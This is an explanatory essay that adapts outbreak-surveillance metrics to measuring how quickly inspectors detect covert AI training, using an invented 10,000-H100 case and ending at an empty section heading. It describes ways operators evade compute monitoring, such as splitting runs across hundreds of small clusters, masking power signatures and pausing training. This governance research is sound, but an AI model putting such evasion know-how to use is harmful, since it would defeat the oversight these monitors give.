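# Measuring how long it takes to detect covert AI training, with methods from disease surveillance

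## Covert AI training, compute monitoring and outbreak surveillance

Covert training is AI training that breaks a rule or agreement and that its operator hides from those who monitor compliance. Compute monitoring means observing AI chips, data centres, power use, supply chains or staff to learn what AI training is taking place. Researchers have proposed it as a way to enforce limits on the largest AI models, and they usually cite nuclear inspections as the precedent. Whether such a limit works depends heavily on how quickly covert training is detected, because a large run can finish within weeks, and once the model exists its owner can copy it without anyone noticing.

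Public health agencies have long measured how quickly they detect disease outbreaks. Statisticians have worked out how quickly a detector can pick up a change in a stream of data, given how many false alarms its users will accept. Both sets of methods are well established in their own fields, but no published evaluation appears to apply the public health frameworks to compute monitoring. Any conclusions drawn from applying them there are therefore proposals rather than established results.

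### Training runs and their size

A training run produces an AI model. Chips pass batches of data through a neural network and, after each batch, adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) was the first detailed proposal for monitoring training runs. It describes runs in which hundreds or thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months.

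One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a run is the total number of FLOP it takes. Chips differ in speed, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. The H100's peak rate is 989 trillion operations a second, according to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. Chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data, so their useful rate is lower. With an assumed rate of $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, about 40% of the peak, 10,000 H100s would perform $10^{25}$ FLOP in about a month:

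$$\frac{10^{25}}{10{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days}$$

Twice as many chips would halve the time. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about 50 years on its own, but 625 such clusters hold 10,000 chips and can train a model together. With distributed training, each cluster can work on its own copy of the model and exchange updates with the others only occasionally. In Parshall's simulations, splitting the work this way adds little to the total computation unless the clusters are numerous, short of memory and poorly connected. A run on 625 minimal clusters would therefore probably take longer than 29 days, but far less than 50 years.

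Some relevant work uses far too little compute for any of these methods to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or around $10^{21}$ FLOP. At the rate above, eight H100s would perform that much computation in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster worldwide.

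### Two monitoring tasks

Inspectors may need to find out whether a known data centre is running prohibited training alongside permitted work such as inference (running a finished model to answer users), or they may need to find a data centre that nobody declared. Arms controllers call the first task checking "correctness" (that declared equipment is doing what its owner says) and the second checking "completeness" (that no equipment is missing from the declaration). Checking correctness alone would miss a training run at an undeclared site.

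Inside a known data centre, inspectors can draw on four channels:

- Power: training alternates about once a second between computing and communication, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for that rhythm in the electricity supply of the whole site.
- Chip telemetry: firmware on each chip can record what the chip does, including occasional copies of the weights in its memory.
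- Network traffic: devices on the cables between chips can intercept the data that passes along them, for comparison with the declared work.
- Whistleblowers: staff can report a violation in confidence, and interviews with them may turn up inconsistencies.

Telemetry and network devices need physical access, so they are no help with a site that nobody has found. The search for undeclared sites relies on other traces:

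- Power: a grid operator can look for a load too large and too steady for the kind of customer on that meter.
- Satellite images: large data centres have visible buildings and cooling equipment, and Parshall treats anything above about 10 megawatts (MW) as easy to spot.
- Chip sales: records of manufacture, sale and export show how many chips exist, and so how many are unaccounted for.
- Whistleblowers: someone who helped to build or run a secret project can reveal it, and Scher suggests cash rewards and asylum for the person's family as incentives.

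The channels differ in whom the inspector has to trust. Kimpson and colleagues point out that chip logs and network taps rely on hardware the operator controls, and interviews and whistleblowing rely on the operator's staff, while a power meter outside the operator's control relies on neither. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful about network taps if both sides vet the devices.

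They also differ in the size of site they can reveal. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s, with cooling included, draw about 26 kilowatts (kW), the average use of some twenty American households. That is roughly 1.6 kW per chip, so the 10 MW threshold for satellites corresponds to about 6,000 H100s. A single site with 10,000 H100s would draw 16 MW, which is above the threshold. If the operator spread the same chips over 625 sites, satellites with a threshold like that would detect none of them.

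Researchers disagree about how promising the search for hidden sites is. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips, because the supply chain is narrow and distributed training lets many small data centres act as one. Parshall is more optimistic about finding sites through their use of grid power, and has a precedent of about the right size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at as many as 4,000 sites, each drawing an estimated 20 to 40 kW. The utility BC Hydro cut the theft by over 80% by comparing the flow through its lines with the readings on customers' meters. This precedent somewhat overstates how well the method would detect covert training, because an operator who pays for the power leaves no gap between the two measurements. The utility would have to rely on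 the size and steadiness of the load, which a larger business on the same meter can mask.

### From the first proposal to the verification reports

Shavit modelled the 2023 proposal on nuclear inspections. The same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries keep to the permitted use. AI chips pose a similar problem because harmless and dangerous models need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Under the proposal, chips would log snapshots of a model's weights, operators would keep a transcript of each run that explains the snapshots, and governments would track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to determine whether the owner had carried out a prohibited run "in the past few months". That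 is a loose standard for measuring detection delay, because the 29-day run above could start and finish well within it.

Later work mostly listed and sorted the options for verification. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, from 2024, grouped ten methods by how much access they need from the country under suspicion. The same year, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of methods needed years of research first, although physical inspections could often replace the missing technology. In 2025 Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of checks (chip features, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) and treated satellite images as only a supplement. That July, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody could yet verify rules about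 what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible.

By 2026 researchers had begun to publish figures for particular sensors. Kimpson and colleagues tested their power detector on simulated recordings lasting five minutes and a full day. Parshall aims to discover hidden sites within two years, reasoning that a covert run lasting longer than that would lose out to a later run with better hardware and methods. The two papers address different tasks and measure time from different starting events, so it is hard to say how long a violator would go undetected.

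AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, proposes a global monitoring network designed much like a disease surveillance system. It would collect data on power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, and anomalies in the data would trigger on-site inspections.

### Proposed rules and the agreements in force

The rules that monitoring might enforce vary a good deal in strictness. Shavit lists a duty to report large runs, bans or approval requirements for runs likely to produce dangerous models, and a duty to add safety measures to a finished model. A threshold could be based on total FLOP, the training data or the model's test scores. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, goes much further. It would halt the development of superintelligent AI by controlling chips and research, and one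 of its limits for an unregistered cluster is 16 H100-equivalents.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, instead proposes that AI developers regularly report how they divide their computing between research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a way to do this but concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think further measures could reduce the error to about 6%.

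As of early December 2026, no international agreement with monitoring of this kind appears to be in force. The United States and China have come closest, but they are still some way from one. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). At that point the United States saw no need for global controls, while China was not opposed to oversight within a United Nations framework (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices for testing advanced models (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The meeting produced an agreement on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*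 (2026) calls "minimum guardrails", and a shared position that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions. Neither side has explained how the military part will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An incident channel depends on each government choosing to report, so it is not a way to detect covert training by a government that stays silent.

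### Outbreak surveillance

Outbreak surveillance is the continuous collection of health data to detect epidemics early. In its traditional form, doctors and laboratories report diagnoses. A newer form, syndromic surveillance, uses signs of illness that appear before a diagnosis, such as absences from work and school, medicine purchases, calls to nurse hotlines, and emergency room visits.

Syndromic surveillance was inspired by a 1993 outbreak in Milwaukee, where a parasite in the water supply made over 400,000 people ill. *Syndromic Surveillance*, a sceptical review published in Issues in Science and Technology in the mid-2000s, reports that officials later found that sales of antidiarrhoea medicine had more than tripled weeks before they knew of the outbreak. The argument is that the city might have prevented thousands of infections if someone had been monitoring those sales.

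A computer compares each day's count with the normal count for that season and day of the week. When the count crosses a preset threshold, the system raises an alarm, which calls for investigation but does not yet confirm an outbreak. Health departments typically wait a day or two to see whether the count stays high or a second source shows the same rise. If either happens, they contact patients and doctors, order tests and send specimens to a laboratory. Much of this is slow because the data are vague. If a hospital expects 50 cases of flu-like illness and sees 55, nobody can tell which five are the extra ones, so investigators have to look into all 55.

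### The shared structure

A health department watching for contaminated water and an inspectorate watching for the 10,000-chip covert run are both waiting for a rare event, and on almost every day they check the data there is nothing to find. Detection delay is counted from onset, but neither knows when onset occurs. In an example from Issues in Science and Technology, an attack exposes 90 people to anthrax at once and their symptoms appear after eight days on average, so the attack is over before people begin to fall ill. The operator of a covert run likewise buys chips, installs them and switches them on before there is any visible sign. Public health officials handle the unknown onset by dating a series of milestones, and an inspectorate would have to choose its own.

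In both fields, background noise varies over time. An attack with flu-like symptoms is harder to notice in winter, because the alarm threshold has to be high enough that ordinary flu doesn't trigger it. A 16-chip site is similarly harder to detect during the day. At one substation meter that Parshall examined, ordinary customers caused daytime jumps of 30 to 53 kW, enough to hide the 26 kW step from such a site switching on. At night, the same step was seven to eight times the noise.

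Investigating alarms takes money and patience, and false alarms add up when many sites are monitored. If about 3,000 US counties each had a system that gave one false alarm every thousand days, they would produce about three false alarms a day. Parshall estimates that 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use more power on average than a 16-chip site. If each had a monitor with the same false-alarm rate as the counties, used here only for illustration, inspectors would face over 900 false alarms a day, or about 340,000 a year. By comparison, there are about 30,000 US workplace safety inspections a year.

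Raising an alarm may do even more political damage between states. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another, but Scher notes that no country has ever done so. AMC Insights proposes that anomalies in the data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

Finally, delay causes different kinds of harm. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so by the time an outbreak is detected, everyone has already been exposed, and officials can only find and treat them. With smallpox, 24 first cases might lead to 72 more about ten days later, so even an intervention on day ten could prevent some or all of the second wave. Covert training resembles smallpox for most of its course and anthrax at the end. The 10,000-chip run adds about $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP a day, and inspectors who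 stop it on day ten prevent about two-thirds of the computation. By day thirty the run is finished, and the weights may already be on other machines. The parallel is weakest in how the target responds to monitoring, since an operator who knows about a power meter can change the load, while a germ does not change its symptoms because a city has started counting medicine sales.

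## Detection delay: which events start and stop the clock

Detection delay is the time between two events, an onset and a detection:

$$D = t_{\text{detection}} - t_{\text{onset}}$$

Measuring detection delay is difficult mainly because covert training has many possible onsets and several events could count as detecting it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports a median delay of 3.0 seconds for a monitor that reads the current a single AI chip draws. That clock starts when prohibited training begins on a chip that already has a sensor attached, and it stops at an alarm. Parshall's two-year target is for finding hidden sites that no inspector knows about, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

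### The CDC timeline

By 2003, about 100 state and local health departments in the United States had some form of syndromic surveillance, but few evaluations dealt with its speed. In *Evaluation Challenges for Syndromic Surveillance*, Sosin and DeThomasis reviewed the 99 abstracts submitted to that year's national conference. Thirty-five set out to evaluate a system, and only 20% of those addressed timeliness at all.

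The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, convened a working group, which published its guidance in 2004. Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, measure timeliness from exposure to the start of a public health intervention. (They use "timeliness" for the elapsed time itself. Here that is the delay, and timeliness means whether the delay is short enough to be useful.)

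They divide this period with ten milestones. Someone is exposed to a germ, develops symptoms and then acts on them, such as by buying medicine or visiting a clinic. The shop or clinic records the event, processes its records and sends them to the health department. The department prepares the data and runs a detection algorithm, which eventually produces an automated alert. Staff then decide whether to investigate, and if they confirm an outbreak, they intervene.

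Buehler and colleagues concede that measuring every milestone may be impractical in a real outbreak, but they still prefer intervals to a single total because delays occur at different stages in different surveillance systems. A pharmacy's database may record a sale immediately, while a clinic may not create a record until hours after the visit, and some providers send their files only once a week. A department choosing between pharmacy and clinic data needs to know the time from exposure to a usable record. If it is choosing between two algorithms, it needs the time from the arrival of the data to the alert. A single total would not show either interval. The drawback, as Sosin and DeThomasis note, is that the timeline "does not specify a single, reproducible measure" of how quickly a system detects outbreaks.

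### Studies with different clocks

For *Evaluation of reporting timeliness of public health surveillance systems for infectious diseases*, CDC researchers Jajosky and Groseclose (2004) searched three decades of literature and found only eight papers that measured reporting delay for particular diseases in the United States. Some started the clock when the patient fell ill, others at diagnosis or at a positive laboratory culture. Some stopped it when the local health department received the report, others when the report reached the national level. Jajosky and Groseclose concluded that the results couldn't be compared because the studies used different start and stop events.

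In the national database for 1999 to 2001, the median delay for pertussis (whooping cough) was 40 days from the onset of illness, 31 from diagnosis, 19 from the laboratory result and 23 from the first report to the local health system. The choice of starting date could therefore roughly double the measured delay.

Part of that gap comes from differences between the patients. The analysis used only the earliest known date for each case, so each of the four medians describes a different group, ranging from 18,750 cases with an onset date to 107 with a first-report date. For meningococcal disease, the median was 12 days from onset but 13 from diagnosis, which could hardly happen if both figures described the same people. Comparing two starting dates properly requires both dates for every case.

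Jajosky and Groseclose recommended that every study describe seven things: the level of the health system, the purpose of the evaluation, the goals of the surveillance, the interval and its two reference dates, the steps within it, whether the delay met the needs of the step under evaluation, and whether it met the goals of the whole system. The advice spread slowly, and *Analysis of timeliness of infectious disease reporting in the Netherlands* (2011) still found no standard measure. *Performance of an Electronic Sentinel Surveillance System for Bacterial Gastroenteritis* (2026) reports that only 1.1% of notifications in a South Korean system arrived late in 2023, with "late" defined as more than seven days after diagnosis. The figure therefore does not measure how long patients had been ill or how quickly the system would notice an outbreak.

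### The 7-1-7 target

A more recent approach defines the events in advance and sets a deadline for each interval. Under the 7-1-7 target, proposed in 2021, a health system should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within 1 day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within 7 days of notification. These actions include starting an investigation, obtaining laboratory confirmation and beginning countermeasures. The World Health Organization has since adopted the target in its general programme of work, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*.

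*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) did the same for Liberia after it had built the target into its routine reporting.

| | Five countries, 2018–2022 (41 events) | Liberia, January 2024–June 2025 (134 events) |
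|---|---|---|
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 71% |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 98% |
| Response complete within 7 days | 49% | 59% |
| Met all three targets | 27% | 43% |
| Median days to detect, notify, respond | 6, 0, 8 | 6, 0, 7 |

The two sets of events are not fully comparable, since mpox made up 61% of the Liberian events and governments had hand-picked the earlier 41. But the breakdown still shows that notification was rarely the slow step in Liberia, so officials there would gain more by speeding up detection and response.

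Two of the definitions matter for compute monitoring: the date of emergence and the date of detection. For a disease that is always present, the date of emergence is the day cases exceed a preset level, and for a newly arrived one, it is the day the first known patient developed symptoms. An AI agreement could likewise define a different start date for each rule. The date of detection is when any source or system first records the event, whether or not anyone recognises it as an outbreak. For covert training, this definition would understate the delay, because a satellite photograph could stop the clock before anyone had looked at it.

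### A timeline for covert training

No published timeline of this kind appears to exist for covert training, so the one below is a proposal modelled on the CDC's. It has eight events on the operator's side and six on the inspectors'. The dates come from an invented case in which an agreement bans training runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP, and an operator secretly plans a run about twice that size on 10,000 H100s in a converted warehouse. The site would draw 16 MW at Parshall's rate per chip, or 13 MW at the rate Scher and Thiergart use. The grid operator sends its meter readings to an inspectorate each month.

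| Event | What happens | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The operator commits to the run | 4 January 2027 |
| Chip acquisition | The first chips arrive | 1 March |
| Construction | Crews start converting the warehouse | 5 April |
| Power-on | The installed chips first draw power | 20 September |
| Start of run | Training begins | 1 October |
| Threshold crossing | The running total passes $10^{25}$ FLOP | 30 October |
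| End of run | Training stops at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 30 November |
| Use | The operator puts the model to work | 14 December |
| Data collected | Inspectors receive the October readings | 4 November |
| Alarm | Software flags the load as too large and steady | 9 November |
| Investigation | Inspectors decide to seek more evidence | 15 November |
| Confirmed finding | Inspectors conclude that a violation took place | 20 December |
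| Notification | They inform the governments able to act | 22 December |
| Action | Authorities cut the power and seize the weights | 17 January 2028 |

Each monitoring channel picks up a different event. Trade records show the purchase of chips, satellite images show construction, and power data show operation. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes long negotiation and delivery times for orders of tens of thousands of chips, so a customs officer might have several chances to notice a purchase.

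These fourteen dates produce many different delays. The table below gives some of them in days, with a minus sign where detection came first.

| Clock starts at | Alarm | Confirmed finding | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 309 | 350 | 378 |
| Construction | 218 | 259 | 287 |
| Power-on | 50 | 91 | 119 |
| Start of run | 39 | 80 | 108 |
| Threshold crossing | 10 | 51 | 79 |
| End of run | −21 | 20 | 48 |
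| Use | −35 | 6 | 34 |

An inspectorate defending its budget could truthfully say that it raised the alarm within ten days of the violation, while a critic could point out that the authorities took more than a year to stop the project.

The intervals also show which stage caused most of the delay. The alarm came 39 days after the run started, and the inspectors received no data from the run for the first 34. A better algorithm could therefore shorten the delay by five days at most, while weekly deliveries could shorten it by nearly four weeks if a week of readings is enough to raise the alarm.

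The threshold crossing is the least stable starting point, because its date depends on the treaty text as well as the operator's actions. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare four proposals that would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. One sets the limit at $10^{24}$ FLOP, one at $10^{25}$ and two at $10^{27}$. Under the lowest limit, which comes from MIRI's draft treaty, the invented run breaks the rule on 4 October and the delay to the alarm is 36 days instead of 10. Under the highest, it never breaks the rule, because 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to perform $10^{27}$ FLOP. MIRI's separate limit on the size of unregistered clusters would move the onset earlier still, to when the operator connects the chips.

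The start of the training run is the better onset for comparing sensors, because it is a physical event that doesn't change when negotiators revise the legal threshold. Crossing that threshold matters for deciding whether and when someone broke the agreement.

### Alarm, confirmed finding and action

The table's columns differ as much as its rows. An alarm is only a reason to investigate, and Kimpson's current monitor raised one during 8.8 hours of entirely permitted work. Confirmation takes judgment. Buehler and colleagues say that confirming an outbreak depends on past experience, the severity of the disease and confidence in the diagnosis, among other things.

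Sosin and DeThomasis want health departments to report how often a signal leads to a response, and what that response is. An inspectorate could report the same things to show whether a long gap between alarm and confirmation came from a hard case or from staff who had stopped taking alarms seriously.

For compute monitoring the gap may be wide, because finding a data centre doesn't establish that a violation took place there. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a warning from Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centres, that even with a perfect analysis of a site "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". Companies rent computing capacity from one another, sometimes under secret contracts. In the invented case, the inspectors take 41 days to get from the alarm to a confirmed finding, and the run ends during that time.

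Research on verification usually leaves out the event in the last column. Koopmanschap and Barten treat detection as the endpoint and don't specify the response. Yet *Verification methods for international AI agreements* counts a warning as early only if it comes before a country has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage, and a warning can't prevent that advantage unless someone acts on it. In the invented case, the alarm came with 21 days of training left, so it was early by this definition if training confers no advantage until it is complete. The action was too late by the same standard, because the operator had already been using the model for over a month.

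"Action" needs a definition too. In the five-country study, responders began at least one of the seven actions within a day of notification in 80% of events, but they completed all seven within a week in only 49%. Cutting the power to a data centre is a quick first action, but confirming that no copy of the weights survives elsewhere could take far longer, and inspectors might never be sure.

### Negative delay

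In an outbreak the exposure comes first and the visible signs follow. Covert training can run the other way round, because the operator has to buy chips and prepare a building before any training starts. If inspectors notice the preparations, the delay counted from the start of the run is negative. Suppose they spot the site $c$ days after construction begins, construction takes $B$ days, and the run starts $s$ days after power-on. Then:

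$$D = c - (B + s)$$

In the invented case, $B$ is 168 and $s$ is 11. If an analyst had noticed new cooling equipment outside the warehouse on 4 June, 60 days into the work, the delay would have been $60 - 179 = -119$ days. The inspectors would have had almost four months to visit before training began.

The faster an operator builds, the less warning construction gives. The largest AI data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives a build time of around two years for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and a reported 122 days for xAI's Colossus 1 cluster. Quartz (2026), using Epoch AI's data, reports a projected 12 months for Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt. Assuming the same 60 days to spot the site and 11 days from power-on to training, inspectors would have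 681 days of warning for a two-year build and 73 days for a 122-day build.

Good evidence shows that outsiders can follow construction once they know where to look. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* used building progress and permit applications to forecast opening dates for sites that were not yet running. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* traces a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, back to an image from 3 May 2024, 165 days before the company announced the project. The image shows two fenced construction yards, which could have been for almost any kind of building. But the analysis began from a site that the company had already made public, and the Federation considers such images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

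A hidden project would also file no honest permits. Analysts would have to rely on other traces instead, such as news reports and social media posts, which Baker and colleagues expect to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Workers could also reveal a project, since the largest ones employ thousands of people. A small site leaves much less evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking cooling units, so there may be no construction to see.

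Whether the delay is negative depends on what the agreement bans. If it bans undeclared data centres as well as large training runs, the sighting on 4 June comes 119 days before the run but up to 60 days after the site became illegal. An evaluator should report a separate delay for each violation, because a monitor that is good at finding data centres may be unable to tell what their chips are computing.

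Imprecise dates can also produce negative delays that don't reflect early detection. Jajosky and Groseclose had no exact date for the arrival of each report, so they used the middle of the reporting week. They then excluded the 67,557 cases with a calculated delay of zero or less. Excluding the shortest delays makes the median longer. An inspectorate with monthly data would also be tempted to exclude such cases, and should first check whether a negative delay reflects a real early warning or only imprecise dates.

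### When the onset is unclear

A run can start legally and become illegal later. Suppose an operator declares a run of $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP under the $10^{25}$ limit, which would take 26 days on 10,000 H100s. The results are promising, so the operator keeps going and crosses the limit on day 29. The crossing doesn't change the power use or the network traffic, so inspectors can date it only by keeping a running total. If they know the chips' speed to within 10%, they can place it only between day 26 and day 32. The operator may have planned the extension from the beginning, but that is hard to establish. The crossing is therefore a more practical onset for this violation, with the start of the run reported beside it. Further training of a finished model could reach its limit much sooner. MIRI's draft would cap it at $10^{23}$ FLOP, which the same chips would perform in about seven hours.

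Pauses also make the delay ambiguous. An operator might train for 10 days, stop for 30 and then continue from the saved weights, with an alarm five days after training resumes. The delay is 45 days by the calendar, 15 days of training, or 5 days if the second stretch counts as a new run. Calendar time measures how long the operator escaped notice, while training time indicates how much compute went into the model, here about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Treating the second stretch as a new run is hard to justify, because an operator could then reset the clock by switching the chips off. Kimpson's median of 3.0 seconds does count separate episodes of training hidden between stretches of permitted work. That is reasonable for testing a sensor, but an inspectorate would also want to know how long the whole project had run.

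Some preparations may come before the agreement. According to one estimate quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, China could start diverting chips a year before a deal and hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity when the deal began, without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". Because buying those chips would have broken no rule at the time, the clock for a ban on undeclared chips would have to start when the agreement took effect or when the deadline for declaring them passed.

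Investigators often won't know when a training run began until the investigation is over, and runs that nobody finds have no measured delay. Buehler and colleagues note that disease investigators often infer the time of exposure from the germ's incubation period and the pattern of cases, and that this is easiest when everyone caught it from one source at one time. Inspectors could similarly use the size of a finished model to estimate roughly when training began. Epoch AI assumes by default that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, and finds that some companies call a data centre operational when it first draws power, others when its computing clusters come online.

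Suppose the inspectors in the invented case seize the model and learn that training took $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and ended on 30 November. They don't know how efficiently the chips ran. If the chips ran at between 30% and 50% of the H100's peak rate, the run lasted between 47 and 78 days and began between 13 September and 14 October. Electricity records show that the site had no power before 20 September, so the run began no earlier than that. The delay from the start of the run to the alarm was therefore between 26 and 50 days.

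## Sensitivity, false alarms and predictive value

Inspectors can measure a delay only for the violations they eventually find. A monitor that catches one covert training run in ten, always within a week, would have a short average delay, and so would one that raises an alarm at every data centre every week. An evaluator therefore also needs to know how many violations the inspectors missed and how many innocent operators they investigated.

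### The two-by-two table

The CDC's general guidance on evaluating surveillance systems dates from 2001. German, Lee and colleagues, in *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, compare what a system reported with what actually happened. Adapted to compute monitoring, the comparison has four cells:

| | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | A: true alarm | B: false alarm |
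| **No alarm** | C: missed violation | D: correctly quiet |

Two of the measures come straight from the guidelines:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{A}{A+C} \qquad\qquad \text{predictive value positive} = \frac{A}{A+B}$$

Specificity, the share of violation-free cases in which the system raises no alarm, is $D/(B+D)$. The remaining share, $B/(B+D)$, is the false-alarm rate per case. An inspectorate can work out predictive value from its own files if it records how each alarm turned out. Sensitivity is harder to work out because it depends on $C$, the number of violations the system missed, which has to come from another source.

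*Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, by Balter, Weiss and colleagues, reports these counts for the city health department's daily monitoring of emergency room visits for vomiting and diarrhoea from November 2001 to August 2004. The software raised 138 alarms about clusters around a particular hospital or postcode, and investigators linked none of them to an outbreak. Over the same period the department investigated 49 outbreaks reported by other routes, and the software had detected none of them. With A at zero, sensitivity and predictive value are both zero. The predictive value is less certain, because patients had usually gone home before anyone could take a specimen and staff wrote up very few of their investigations, so some of the 138 clusters may have been real.

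Sensitivity and predictive value are two of the nine attributes in the CDC guidelines, and timeliness is another. The other six could apply to compute monitoring roughly as follows:

- Simplicity: a meter reading should pass through few organisations before someone acts on it.
- Flexibility: the monitor should keep working, at little extra cost, when operators adopt new chips or negotiators move a threshold.
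- Data quality: inspectors need records they can check. *FLOP Around and Find Out* points out that the FLOP thresholds in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 rest entirely on developers' own reports.
- Acceptability: companies and governments have to be willing to take part. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, sees serious constitutional problems in the United States if monitoring requires access to encrypted user data.
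- Representativeness: the violations that inspectors find should resemble the ones that occur, and not come only from the countries or buildings that are easiest to watch.
- Stability: sensors should rarely fail, and inspectors should log every outage, since an operator could train during one.

German and colleagues warn that strengthening one attribute can weaken another. For example, network taps inside a data centre might improve data quality but make the arrangement unacceptable to the company that owns the centre.

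### Windows, runs, facilities and programmes

New York's figures give no value for D, because counting quiet periods requires first deciding how long a period is. *Alarm Variables for Dengue Outbreaks*, a study in Asia and Latin America, reports no specificity because the researchers found it too difficult to define periods with neither an alarm nor an outbreak.

The same monitor can look mediocre or almost perfect depending on the period used to calculate its specificity. Suppose it gives an average of one false alarm per facility every ten years, at random times. Its specificity is about 90% per year, 99.97% per day and 99.9999% per five-minute window. Reporting a rate in calendar time, such as false alarms per facility per year, makes it harder to exaggerate the monitor's performance.

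Sensitivity and predictive value also need a stated unit. German and colleagues distinguish between detecting individual cases of a disease and detecting outbreaks, and a system can do well at one and badly at the other. Yemen's electronic early warning system sent 2,075 alerts in 2013, according to *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance*. Of these, 1,561 proved true, a predictive value of 75%, but only six (0.3%) were outbreaks.

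Reviews that mix the two levels are hard to interpret. Zhang (2026), in *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, pools results from several countries and reports a predictive value of 36%, with a 95% interval from 14% to 66%. One study in the review puts the Yemeni system at 95.3%. That matches the share of alerts verified in 2017, when the system sent over 120,000 true alerts and detected five outbreaks. Dividing five by the total number of alerts would understate the system's performance, because thousands of alerts may have belonged to the same outbreak. But the 95.3% figure does not measure how often an alert led officials to a new outbreak.

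For covert training, four levels seem useful:

| Level | Sensitivity is the share of... | Count false alarms per... |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | windows containing prohibited training that trigger an alarm | window |
| Run | prohibited runs that trigger an alarm before they end | permitted run |
| Facility | violating facilities flagged within a year | facility per year |
| Covert programme | programmes in which inspectors find at least one site or run | country per year |

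Sensitivity can differ widely between the first two levels, as it does for the power detector built by Kimpson and colleagues. In their simulations, the most effective disguise hides training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, so sensitivity per window can fall to 27%. Over a full day, the detector still catches at least 87% of runs disguised this way.

The false-alarm rates also differ, at 1% for the short observations and 0.1% per run for the long ones. If inspectors treated every five-minute window as a separate test, a 1% rate would produce almost three false alarms a day at each site. One test a day at 0.1% would produce one about every 2.7 years. Quoting the sensitivity from one level with the false-alarm rate from the other would misstate the detector's performance.

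At the level of the programme, weak detection at each site can add up. Take the run spread over 625 clusters of 16 chips, and suppose inspectors have only a 1% chance of detecting any one cluster. If those chances are independent, the probability of detecting at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{625} \approx 99.8\%$$

Independence is a generous assumption because one operator would probably use the same disguise everywhere, and if it works at one site it may work at all of them. In the extreme case, where either all the clusters are detected or none are, the probability of detection is still 1%.

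Inspectors could also find one cluster without recognising the larger programme, since sixteen unregistered chips might look like a minor breach by a small company. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when patients with the same illness turn up at different clinics. German and colleagues describe how Minnesota used molecular subtypes of *E. coli* to recognise outbreaks that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Inspectors would need comparable evidence, perhaps traffic between sites or copies of the same weights, to show that separate clusters were training one model.

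### What counts as a violation

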